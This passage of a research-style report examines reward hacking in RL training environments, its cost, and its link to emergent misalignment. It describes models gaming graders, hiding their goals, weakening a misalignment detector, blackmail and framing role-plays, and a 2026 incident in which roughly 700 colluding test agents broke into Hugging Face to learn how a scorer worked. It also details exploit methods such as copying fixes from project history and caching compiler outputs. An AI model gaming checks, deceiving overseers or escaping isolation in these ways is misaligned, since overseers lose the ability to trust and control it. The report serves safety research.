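*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a much lower estimate of \$10 to \$1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at \$0.10 to \$1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs) fall within that range, so the disagreement is about the cost of one attempt, which Mechanize puts at \$7.50. Part of the gap comes from the length of the attempts. Mechanize also used the retail price of computing time, reasoning that a developer could have sold that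 time to customers, but this overstates the cost unless the developer is short of capacity. Mechanize sells carefully made environments, so it gains if developers believe that cheap ones are wasteful.

Suppose a model learns nothing from a task except how to cheat on it. If the task cost \$200, the developer also wastes up to \$2,400 of computing by Mechanize's estimate, but possibly as little as \$10 by Redwood Research's. If the task cost \$2,000, the computing is worth at most slightly more than the task. Now suppose that one task in five fails this way and the average task costs \$1,000. The expected loss per task, counting both its price and the computing, is then about \$680 by Mechanize's estimate and between \$200 and \$400 by Redwood Research's. Hardening that prevents most of this loss is therefore worth several hundred dollars per task if Mechanize is right, but possibly less than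 \$200 if Redwood Research is.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Halfway through that year, the people Barber and Denain questioned still mostly reported prices of \$200 to \$2,000. Even if the forecast was too high, a flawed environment can waste part of the much larger sum spent on computing. Barber and Denain compare a reported plan by Anthropic to spend over \$1 billion on environments in a year with a projected \$19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

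This argument explains why developers want sound environments, but it doesn't measure how much more capable their models become. It rests on the assumption that the money spent on a gamed task is wasted. In the runs by Lu and colleagues, gamed tasks sometimes did harm because the habit of gaming spread, and sometimes still taught the model something.

### Better environments and the overall trend

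Redwood Research argues that a general clean-up of environments should not be expected to produce a jump in capability, even if loopholes waste a lot. It says AI companies had been buying better environments all along, and that a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 came from doing so. It was responding to people who thought companies had scaled up RL with very poor environments and that progress would jump once they had good ones. In Redwood Research's view, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, so future improvements in environments are needed just to keep the trend going.

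The post also discusses whether companies neglected environments until recently. If so, the people and money now going into environments would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection is that AI models will soon build good environments for themselves. Redwood Research expects this to happen gradually, with models first helping people build mediocre environments, so it sees no reason to expect a sudden jump.

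This is a sound argument against expecting a jump, but it doesn't show that hardening has little effect on capability. Redwood Research itself expects the quality of environments to matter a lot, though probably not more than every other factor, and it says that progress would have slowed without such advances. If better environments help sustain the trend, then people who help build them do too. The argument does help put the effect of hardening in proportion, because environments are one input among several, and freedom from loopholes is only one aspect of a good environment, along with realism, variety and the right difficulty.

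Progress since then has been fast. Redwood Research's 2025 post extrapolated the existing trend and projected that, within three years, models would complete half of all self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In a later post, Redwood Research describes these time horizons as doubling every few months. This pace is compatible with Redwood Research's view, but also with the view that better environments sped up progress a lot while another source of progress slowed down.

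Aggregate trends can't separate these possibilities, because developers used more computing power, longer training, different algorithms and new tasks all at once from one model to the next, and they don't publish how much they changed each one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that data on how RL scales are thin, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3. Cleaner environments would make RL more efficient, but so would a better training algorithm.

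The tests behind such trends can also have loopholes, so a model's score may fall when it stops cheating even as its real ability rises, as the 92% and 20% in the Tencent experiment illustrate. Better environments might then show up as a slowdown in the trend.

### A rough range

Redwood Research offers a rule of thumb that helps to turn wasted computing into time: using computing power four times as effectively is worth about half a year of progress. If loopholes waste a share $w$ of all the computing that goes into training a model, closing every one of them is like having $1/(1-w)$ times as much of it. That brings progress forward by

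$$6 \times \log_4 \frac{1}{1-w} \ \text{months}$$

| Share of training compute wasted | Equivalent increase in compute | Progress brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | about a week |
| 10% | 1.11 times | about two weeks |
| 20% | 1.25 times | about a month |
| 50% | 2 times | about three months |

For a leading developer that already hardens its environments and monitors its training runs, the plausible gain ranges from almost nothing to about a month. RL is only part of training, so even if a fifth of RL tasks taught nothing but cheating, less than a fifth of the total would be wasted. A developer would gain the three months in the last row only if it were losing half of everything it spends. Redwood Research's reasoning about botched training runs also applies here, because a company losing that much could train on fewer, better tasks until it had fixed the rest. A developer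 with poor environments and no monitoring, such as a newcomer to RL, could gain far more, perhaps as much as the small model did.

These estimates are for a one-time gain from closing *all* the remaining loopholes, and one group of researchers would close only some of them. The gain doesn't compound. Thaman expects later models to find subtler exploits, so developers would have to keep hardening their environments to keep the gain.

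It is fairly certain that hardening an environment raises capability, at least where an exploit would otherwise have dominated training, because the mechanism is clear and the one close comparison found a large effect. Confidence in the size of the gain is low, because the share of computing that loopholes waste at leading developers is a guess and the rule of thumb is one organisation's judgement. The estimate could also be too low if a few exploitable tasks can spoil what a model learns from many sound ones.

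## What hardening does for alignment, and what cheaper fixes achieve

Closing the loopholes in training environments makes a model more capable and perhaps better behaved. How much its behavior improves depends on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Several teams have studied this since late 2025, and they disagree about how much learning to cheat worsens a model's behavior outside the training tasks. Some also tried easier fixes, which leave the loopholes open but change what the model learns from exploiting them.

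### What a model learned from cheating at Anthropic

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated situations, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

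They began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through RL. They then gave it information about three loopholes, each a general way to make a test suite report success without a working solution. In one version of the experiment, the instructions for each task described the loopholes. In another, they used *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which meant training the model on invented blog posts, news articles and research papers until it learned the loopholes described in them. Finally, they trained the model with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where the loopholes worked.

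Six evaluations then tested for misconduct unrelated to passing tests. One asked the model about its goals, and two asked it batches of open-ended questions. Another used a simple cipher to offer the model a way to get itself copied out of its developer's control. The other two were role-plays. In "monitor disruption", the model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has material it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In "frame colleague", the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if the firm catches one more human trader breaking the rules, and it can invent the evidence.

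Misalignment rose across all the evaluations when the model began to cheat. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, gives examples. Asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should not admit this, then made up a harmless answer. Asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to deceive. The study's nearest equivalent to hardening was a comparison run that penalised cheating instead of rewarding it, and misalignment did not rise in that run.

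Ordinary safety training repaired only part of the damage. After Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. *Inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during RL that exploiting the grader is allowed, worked much better. The model still cheated, but its misalignment on the evaluations was about 75% to 90% lower, whereas instructions that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment worse. The usual explanation is that rewarding permitted cheating does not train the model to act like one that breaks rules.

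### Weaker effects in other models

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because they don have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute from open components. They used two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and two sizes of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. The tasks were competition programming problems with the same three kinds of loophole. They dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations because smaller models often deflected the question about goals and could not read the cipher. They also replaced the judging models with one stricter judge because the originals had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment.

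Both Olmo models learned to cheat from the synthetic documents alone. These are their rates of misaligned behaviour after RL, with two runs for each size:

| Model | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
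| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect comes from one role-play, in which a badly misaligned model frames a colleague in 65% of trials. Golechha and colleagues also trained each model in the same environments with the loopholes disabled. The 7B model became somewhat more misaligned even then, so only the 32B model shows a clear increase that cheating can explain. GPT-OSS never learned to cheat from the documents alone. It did learn when its instructions also described the loopholes, and the larger version then scored as less misaligned than before.

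Training on documents about reward hacking made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS more misaligned before any RL had taken place. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect for Claude. Researchers who compare only the original model with the final one would therefore wrongly attribute this earlier damage to cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program would fail these tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, and the instructions told it how. They gave each model a misalignment score averaged over ten measures: the two role-plays and eight ratings from Petri, an automated auditor that stages conversations with a model and grades its conduct. They ran each condition five times, which matters because RL runs vary a lot. Misalignment rose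 as the models learned to cheat, and the five runs without any countermeasure ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed also ended up less misaligned.

This is good evidence that closing the loopholes prevents the damage, but it doesn't show what the models learned instead. If the patched problems kept their wrong tests, almost no attempt could have earned a reward, and the control models would have stayed close to the original Llama. Developers harden environments so that models learn to do the real work, and models that learn it might change in other ways.

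Timing also seems to matter. Misalignment rose while the models were switching from honest attempts to cheating, then stopped rising once they cheated on nearly every attempt. Jose and Stastny attribute the plateau to GRPO, whose advantages vanish when every attempt passes. These runs lasted only 24 steps. A developer that finds a loophole after the switch can stop further reinforcement of cheating, but the model may already be more broadly misaligned.

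In other experiments, models cheated a great deal but showed no wider misconduct as a result. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with RL alone on a varied set of coding environments. The models discovered the loopholes without being told about them, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, particularly in coding tasks or where the scoring was easy to guess. But their results on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed near zero, apart from some failures on monitor disruption that Kimi had shown before training. Partway through, the researchers added instructions calling reward hacking unsafe and unacceptable, which briefly reduced the cheating but had no effect on misalignment.

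*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, falls between these results. It describes four small "vulnerability games" in which models learned to look safe only in test-like situations, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that pleased an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score field. The exploits carried over to other settings only to a limited extent. Models trained on another model's outputs also picked up its exploits, and in several cases exploits were harder to remove when learned through RL than by imitation. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed level or improved while the exploits spread. A developer that uses one model's outputs to train the next could therefore pass on an exploit from an environment it has since repaired.

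### Why the studies disagree

The most plausible explanation is that models differ in what they associate with cheating. A model learns from human text to associate cheating with dishonesty, so when RL rewards it for cheating, the update may strengthen everything the model associates with it. The effect of inoculation prompting supports this, since permission to cheat makes the wider damage far smaller even though the exploits and rewards are the same. Jose and Stastny found further support when they trained Llama on 19,000 synthetic documents claiming that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it gave many more consequentialist answers, but learning to cheat had no such effect on Llama without the documents.

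Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate cheating with bad character less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of being any particular character. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Kimi and GPT-OSS become broadly misaligned when researchers train them to imitate insecure code. They therefore have associations of this kind that some training can activate. Learning to cheat through RL, without an introduction to the subject, seems to activate them less.

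The studies also differ in how the models learned of the loopholes. Anthropic, the UK institute, and Jose and Stastny all described the loopholes to their models in instructions or documents. The UK institute's instructions also asked the model not to use them, so a model that cheated was disobeying an explicit request. In the experiments with Kimi and GPT-OSS, the models first found cheating by chance. The later ban made it disobedience, but by then cheating was already a habit, and the models never mentioned the ban in their reasoning.

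A greater variety of loopholes could lead to more misalignment or less. A model can memorise three exploits that work on every problem. Golechha and colleagues expect that many different exploits would force it to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which would produce more misalignment. The results for Kimi and GPT-OSS suggest the opposite, since their environments had many more kinds of exploit and produced less misalignment. Perhaps a model learns varied loopholes as separate tricks, whereas repeating a single trick comes to define how it acts. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

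Measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. When the UK team trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, which is how researchers first discovered emergent misalignment, its overall score rose by only about four percentage points. Either such models don't shift far or these evaluations miss the shift. One of the misaligned models also behaved better when its instructions mentioned that it was being evaluated, so tests could miss part of the problem.

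Olmo models trained with a strong penalty for straying from the original model still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning continued to read like a real attempt to solve the problem. These models also showed less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues think the models may have memorised the exploit, which would teach them little else. The researchers also warn that misalignment is harder to detect in a model whose reasoning doesn't match its actions. When a reader of their post removed the reasoning from one of the published models, it still cheated in all 20 samples.

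Closing loopholes prevents the habit of cheating, which spread to new tasks in nearly every experiment. Whether it also prevents lying, sabotage and blackmail depends on the model and on how it came to cheat. The spread from cheating to these other behaviors was large in Claude, clear in Llama, inconsistent in Olmo and absent in Kimi. Claude's result deserves the most weight because Claude is the closest of these to the models that raise the most concern, and Anthropic's environments were the most realistic. But it is one company's result on one family of models, and researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts to produce such an effect.

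### The motive that hardening leaves in place

The safety argument for hardening covers reward-seeking as well as the habit of cheating. But a model that aims only for a high score also does the work when there is no loophole, and gets rewarded for it, which limits how much hardening can help against reward-seeking.

The limit follows from the GRPO update. Suppose that in a share $q$ of attempts the model is thinking about how to get a high score, and in the rest it is thinking about how to do what the user wants. Let $b$ be the pass rate of the score-directed attempts and $a$ that of the task-directed ones. The group's mean reward is $qb + (1-q)a$, so the average push on score-directed attempts, before any division by the standard deviation, is

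$$b - \big(qb + (1-q)a\big) = (1-q)(b-a)$$

The motive gains ground if score-directed attempts pass more often, and it loses ground if they pass less often.

In the earlier example, 64 attempts at a bug produced 4 real solutions, 12 copies of the official fix and 48 failures. If 16 of these attempts were score-directed, including all 12 copies and one real solution, then 13 of the 16 pass while the loophole is open, compared with 3 of the 48 task-directed attempts. That makes $b$ about 81% and $a$ about 6%, and the push on score-directed attempts is +0.56. Once someone deletes the history, only one of the 16 passes, so both pass rates are 6.25% and the push is zero.

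So hardening removes a strong pressure towards reward-seeking without adding any against it. Training now discourages the 12 futile searches through the history. But it reinforces the one score-directed attempt that fixed the bug as much as the three task-directed ones, along with any reasoning in that attempt about what the grader would accept. A reward-seeking model can stop searching for loopholes and remain a reward-seeker, because it now scores by solving the task.

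Either $a$ or $b$ could end up slightly larger. If a score-directed model keeps wasting effort on loopholes that don't exist, $b$ falls below $a$ and the motive weakens. Rewarding short attempts would have a similar effect, since thinking about the grader makes an attempt longer. But every realistic grader differs a little from what the designer wants, so attention to what the grader checks will often raise the score. A model that tries to predict which edge cases the hidden tests cover has an advantage over one that works from what Astropy's users need. This keeps $b$ a little above $a$ even when nobody would call the behaviour cheating.

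Hardening still helps to preserve a model's good motives if it enters RL with them, because it removes the pressure towards reward-seeking. But it will not fix a model that already seeks reward. It also makes the problem harder to notice, because reward-seekers and honest models then behave alike in training and would differ later, in work that nobody grades carefully.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) offers some experimental evidence that rewarding only honest results isn't enough. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and it did so 28% of the time. They discarded every such answer, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model to imitate the 146 remaining honest solutions. For this training, they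 removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompt. Afterwards the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning that led to the honest answers seems to explain this. In half of the 146 examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, it considered building in a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function anyway. By imitating such examples, the model learned to think about passing tests, and on new problems that thinking more often led it to special-case them. Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks it supports his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the result, so the reasons for a good action matter as well as the action.

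Unlike hardened RL, the experiment used imitation on a small dataset, and swapping the instructions had filled the examples with more talk of tests than the model would normally produce. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after training on the same examples. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The experiment still shows that a perfect grader can reward a line of thought that later leads to cheating. No one has measured how much this happens in ordinary RL in sound environments.

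### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs the incident. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. An estimated 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

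The agents could already produce the codes that were meant to prove success, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained a code by the wrong route. According to Wijk and colleagues, their main aim in attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

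This looks like large-scale reward-seeking by models that targeted the grader itself. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. They also seemed inclined to help their peers, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show that environments with loopholes caused it or that hardened ones would have prevented it. It does show that impossible tasks can do harm. If honest work can't succeed, even an environment with no known loophole pushes capable agents to look for one, so hardening has to include checking that each task has a solution.

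### Fixes that leave the loopholes open

Inoculation prompting is attractive mainly because developers will not find every loophole. They have to know where a flaw is to harden an environment against it, whereas a sentence in the instructions covers flaws that nobody has discovered. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for undetected reward hacks.

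Independent evidence on whether inoculation works is mixed. Jose and Stastny told models, for example, that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The inoculated models cheated, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings on Olmo 7B and found no benefit, and the highest misalignment rates on the two role-plays came from models with permission to cheat. But they tested one small model, with one run per wording and a penalty setting that tended to suppress misalignment anyway, so there was little for inoculation to prevent. Jose and Stastny's results are better evidence because they come from five runs per condition on a model ten times as large, and they agree with Anthropic's.

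The protection may also be less complete than it looks from the scores. Anthropic found that in some cases, training for more passes over the same data weakened the protection. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well on standard tests but badly in situations that resemble its training. Anthropic's own model did this after ordinary safety training, behaving well in conversation but not in programming.

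Inoculation prompting also doesn't provide the capability gain of hardening. The loophole still earns reward, so in the example with 64 attempts, copied fixes still get three quarters of the upward push. Permission to cheat may even increase their share, since Olmo learned to cheat fastest when its instructions encouraged it. If encouragement turned 12 of the failed attempts into copies, there would be 24 copies and 4 real solutions. The real solutions would then get a seventh of the upward push instead of a quarter, and the advantage of each would fall from +1.73 to +1.13. A developer that relied on inoculation alone would get a model that cheats on its users' tasks without malice, so the developer would still have a commercial reason to close the loopholes.

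Inoculation prompting suits researchers who worry about speeding up capabilities, because it seems to provide much of the protection against wider misconduct with no speed-up and almost no extra work. It does much less to reduce reward-seeking itself, because an instruction saying that the only goal is to pass the tests practically describes that motive. Researchers hope the model will treat the instruction as a rule for that one situation.

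Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, which would help if someone else later trained it in leaky environments. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model adopted this opinion, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and it learned to cheat sooner. A model's stated approval of reward hacking therefore doesn't predict how learning to cheat will affect it. The researchers conclude that such documents can create a new association, like the one with consequentialism, but could not override an old one at the scale they tested. Developers train on far more text of this kind, so a larger effort might succeed.

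*Recontextualization* means collecting a model's attempts under one set of instructions, then training on them as if they were responses to another. The effect depends on the direction of the change. In the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, cheating increased when attempts made under encouragement to cheat became training examples for a neutral prompt. To reduce cheating, a developer collects attempts under instructions that discourage it and trains on them as if the instructions had permitted it. The model then learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. Anthropic cites 2025 work by Azarbal and colleagues in which applying inoculation prompting this way during RL reduced reward hacking.

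This should preserve more of the capability gain than plain inoculation, because a model discouraged from cheating tries it less often, so a larger share of the reinforcement goes to honest work. It can't guarantee the whole gain while successful cheats still earn full reward. *Steering RL Training* rightly compares models trained with such fixes to one trained without the loophole, measuring both performance and cheating, since a fix can stop the cheating and still leave a weaker model.

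A more ambitious proposal, still untested, would let the model report a loophole in a task instead of exploiting it. The model would describe the flaw and demonstrate it with two nearly identical wrong answers, one of which passes because it uses the exploit. Judging models would check the claim, a person would confirm it, and the model would earn slightly more than full marks. Honesty would then earn a higher score than cheating, making this the only one of these fixes that directly rewards a good motive. But it would also train models to search for loopholes, and a less honest model or a dishonest user could abuse that skill.

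Developers would also have to act on reports quickly, because the update can favor reporting a flaw over fixing the bug. Suppose the 12 attempts that copied the fix had instead reported the leftover history and each earned 1.1. Their advantage would be +1.78, compared with +1.57 for the 4 attempts that solved the bug. If the task stayed in use, the model would learn to specialize in reporting this one flaw, and it would learn as little about fixing bugs as it did from copying. The capability gain comes only when someone repairs the task, whether the model or a person found the loophole.

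## Who builds environments already, and what outsiders add

Companies that train AI models already spend a lot of money building environments and checking them for loopholes. A safety researcher's contribution therefore depends on which loopholes these companies miss and how long they take to find the others.

### Suppliers, prices and quality control

Barber and Denain described several kinds of environment supplier in January 2026. AI developers have in-house teams. Specialised start-ups sell environments for software, maths, finance and other fields. Older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Customers value these companies because they can put many workers on a project at short notice. Software companies also partner with AI developers, as Shopify and Stripe have with OpenAI, and probably help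 to build environments around their own products.

An environment can be as small as one code project with one bug, or as large as a working copy of an office application that supports hundreds of tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about \$20,000, but one person said a faithful copy of Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around \$300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and vendors charge more for exclusive use.

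Figures for the whole market are poor. In September 2025, The Information reported only that Anthropic had discussed spending a billion dollars on environments in a year. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives a newer figure of roughly half a billion dollars for the data that American companies sell to Chinese developers, which includes an unspecified amount for environments. Neither figure shows how much money goes into closing loopholes.

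Customers want sound environments, but vendors find them hard to supply. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking that a grader resists reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but vendors struggle to supervise them and to make sure they don't hand the work to a language model. One founder said the company could earn more if it could produce enough tasks of the required quality. A researcher at a developer complained that many vendors quickly generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

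Developers have also been moving the work in-house to avoid vendors' margins, keep their training priorities secret and use expertise they already have. This matters for hardening because a developer's own staff can read what the model did in the environment, which a vendor often can't. Some of the founders didn't know whether their customers used an environment for RL or to collect example solutions. A vendor can test a grader before selling it, but usually only the customer sees how a model exploits it during training.

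### Xiaomi's hack agent

The Chinese company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). The technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), explains how Xiaomi's LLM-Core team hardened its training environments, apparently for its own reasons.

Before training, a coding agent attempted each software task four times. A second agent read the fixes, test results and logs, worked out what a correct solution needed, and flagged wrong solutions that had passed and right ones that had failed. In the security tasks, the model has to trigger one particular bug. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader accepts a crash only if its type and location match the original bug report.

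The team then deleted later commits, build logs, leftover patches and caches, and cut the environments off from the network. Next, it used a *hack agent*, a model tasked with finding the remaining exploits. The team gave the agent examples from earlier experiments, and it also found many exploits that nobody had seen during training. Repeated repairs kept exposing new weaknesses, so the team continued until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

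Xiaomi's team kept hardening the environments during training. They regularly checked the model's attempts for new tricks, and on many coding tasks a grading model set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt had used a leaked answer. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. If that share refers to all of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each training step, it could still mean up to 500 per step. The figure also leaves out any cheating that Xiaomi missed, and a model can learn to hide its exploits from a monitor, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

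Xiaomi spent \$2.6 million on RL for the larger model, and grading took 12.7% of that, or about \$330,000. The grading model catches cheats, and on coding tasks it also ranks the quality of solutions that pass the tests. When the team trained the smaller model without this ranking, its attempts grew rapidly longer and its pass rate stopped improving sooner. It also picked up habits such as suppressing error messages and loosening validation checks, which help code pass tests but make it harder to maintain. Models trained with the ranking tended to write smaller and more precise fixes.

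Xiaomi wanted code that its users could maintain, so it targeted behaviour that the tests had rewarded. This is good evidence that developers care about more than test scores. Xiaomi also turned MiMo's early cheating into training examples in which the model identifies its faulty reasoning, corrects it and continues with the actual task. A safety team might well have proposed the same approach.

### 305 fixes during one training run

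The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as an organisation of up to nine agents that share files and a message board. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how they audited its 147 environments before training and then again every one to three days during the run, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The most common problems included these:

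| Problem | Typical case | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages reveal hidden tests or the expected answer | 60 |
| Constant answers | A program that always reports an error earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The fix is in the project's history or on the web | 14 |
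| Crashes | Memory limits or stalled servers end the session | 49 |
| Wrong grading | The reference answer is wrong, or nobody could pass the task | 34 |

As the last two rows show, many of the 305 fixes were ordinary maintenance that closed no loophole. That maintenance still affects what the model learns. If a good attempt scores zero because a server stalled, the model is trained as if the attempt had failed.

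The exploits were often ingenious. In one environment, the agents had to write a C compiler. They could see the test programs and use gcc, an existing compiler, which the set-up needed for the final steps. To catch memorised answers, the environment graded each compiler again on altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent ran gcc on all the test programs, stored the results, and looked them up with a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. Its submission recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. Zarov and colleagues then altered the programs more deeply, for example by rewriting constants and adding redundant brackets, and the stored results failed on 98.6% of them.

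An exploit like this is easy to notice because its score is far too high. Zarov and colleagues routinely examined the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and looked for large clusters of identical scores. In another programming task, 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74 points, which turned out to be the score for printing "error" every time. But a copied bug fix passes the tests just as a genuine fix does, so neither check would find it. For these cases they searched the logs for suspicious commands, such as a request for a later commit, but this search catches only tricks that somebody has thought of.

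When one loophole was closed, the agents also tended to switch to another. After the team removed the project history, the best-known loophole, from a set of bug-fixing tasks, agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and earned about 87% of all the reward in the sample.

### Leaks in Xiaomi's released environments

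Xiaomi published some of its environments along with the models, so others could check them. General Reasoning used them to train Avalon-M1-Mini. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, the finished solution was still on the project's main branch, where a model could have read it with a single command.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, give a much higher figure, reporting that two thirds of the released environments had leaks in their Git logs. They don't explain how the leaks were counted, though they link to a post on the subject by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Both figures may be right if they measure different things, because a log can reveal part of an answer, for instance in a commit description, without containing the whole solution. Zarov and colleagues give exact numbers and say what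 they counted, so their figure is safer to use. That rate is still high for a developer that had tested its environments until its hack agent found nothing.

It isn't clear how the leaks survived. Xiaomi may have cleaned the copies it trained on but released others, or its cleaning rule may have had a gap. The rule removed every commit after a task's starting point, which works when the answer is a later bug fix. But Xiaomi also makes tasks from functions already in a project, and then the answer may be in the older code that the rule keeps. If only the released copies were affected, MiMo learned nothing bad from the leaks, but anyone who trains on the unchecked release is worse off.

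Public environments from other sources had similar flaws. Zarov and colleagues found that one well-known collection exposed the official fix through the project history and another listed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for weak tests rather than leaked answers, by writing incorrect fixes and checking whether they passed. Incorrect fixes passed on 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on a quarter of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, another public collection.

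Rajan also compared the results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models succeeded about 14 percentage points more often when the tests were weak. The models may not have been cheating, since a weak test also passes an honest fix that happens to be wrong. Either way, the result shows that outsiders can find flaws in environments that developers have used heavily for years, if the environments are public.

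### The case for leaving it to the developers

Developers have the access that the work requires. Zarov and colleagues write that they first found many kinds of flaw in the model's attempts, not in code review, even though they had audited the environments beforehand. An outsider who sees an environment but not the attempts has to guess what the model will try. A hack agent helps, but Xiaomi still expected training to reveal tricks that its hack agent had missed.

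Developers also have the money and a direct motive. According to ChinaTalk, all of the improvement between models of the same generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, comes from post-training, a large part of which is RL. If so, a broken environment delays a company's next product. CAISI notes that leading developers describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training. Adams and colleagues at Poolside concluded that developers can no longer judge an attempt by its outcome alone and have to consider how the model reached it. They also called for a continual search for new hacks.

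Safety research has strengthened this motive. Zarov and colleagues begin their account of hardening with Anthropic's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, and Adams and colleagues also link to it. Both companies would probably have fixed their environments anyway to get better models, but the study gave their engineers a reason to care about exploits that don't affect the score. Anthropic didn't have to repair another company's tasks to have this effect.

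### Where the commercial motive stops

A developer gains less from each further repair. Once it filters out the cheating it can detect, as Xiaomi does, it probably has most of the capability gain already, as Lu and colleagues' monitored models did. Training still rewards the loopholes the filter misses, but the developer has little commercial reason to spend weeks looking for them.

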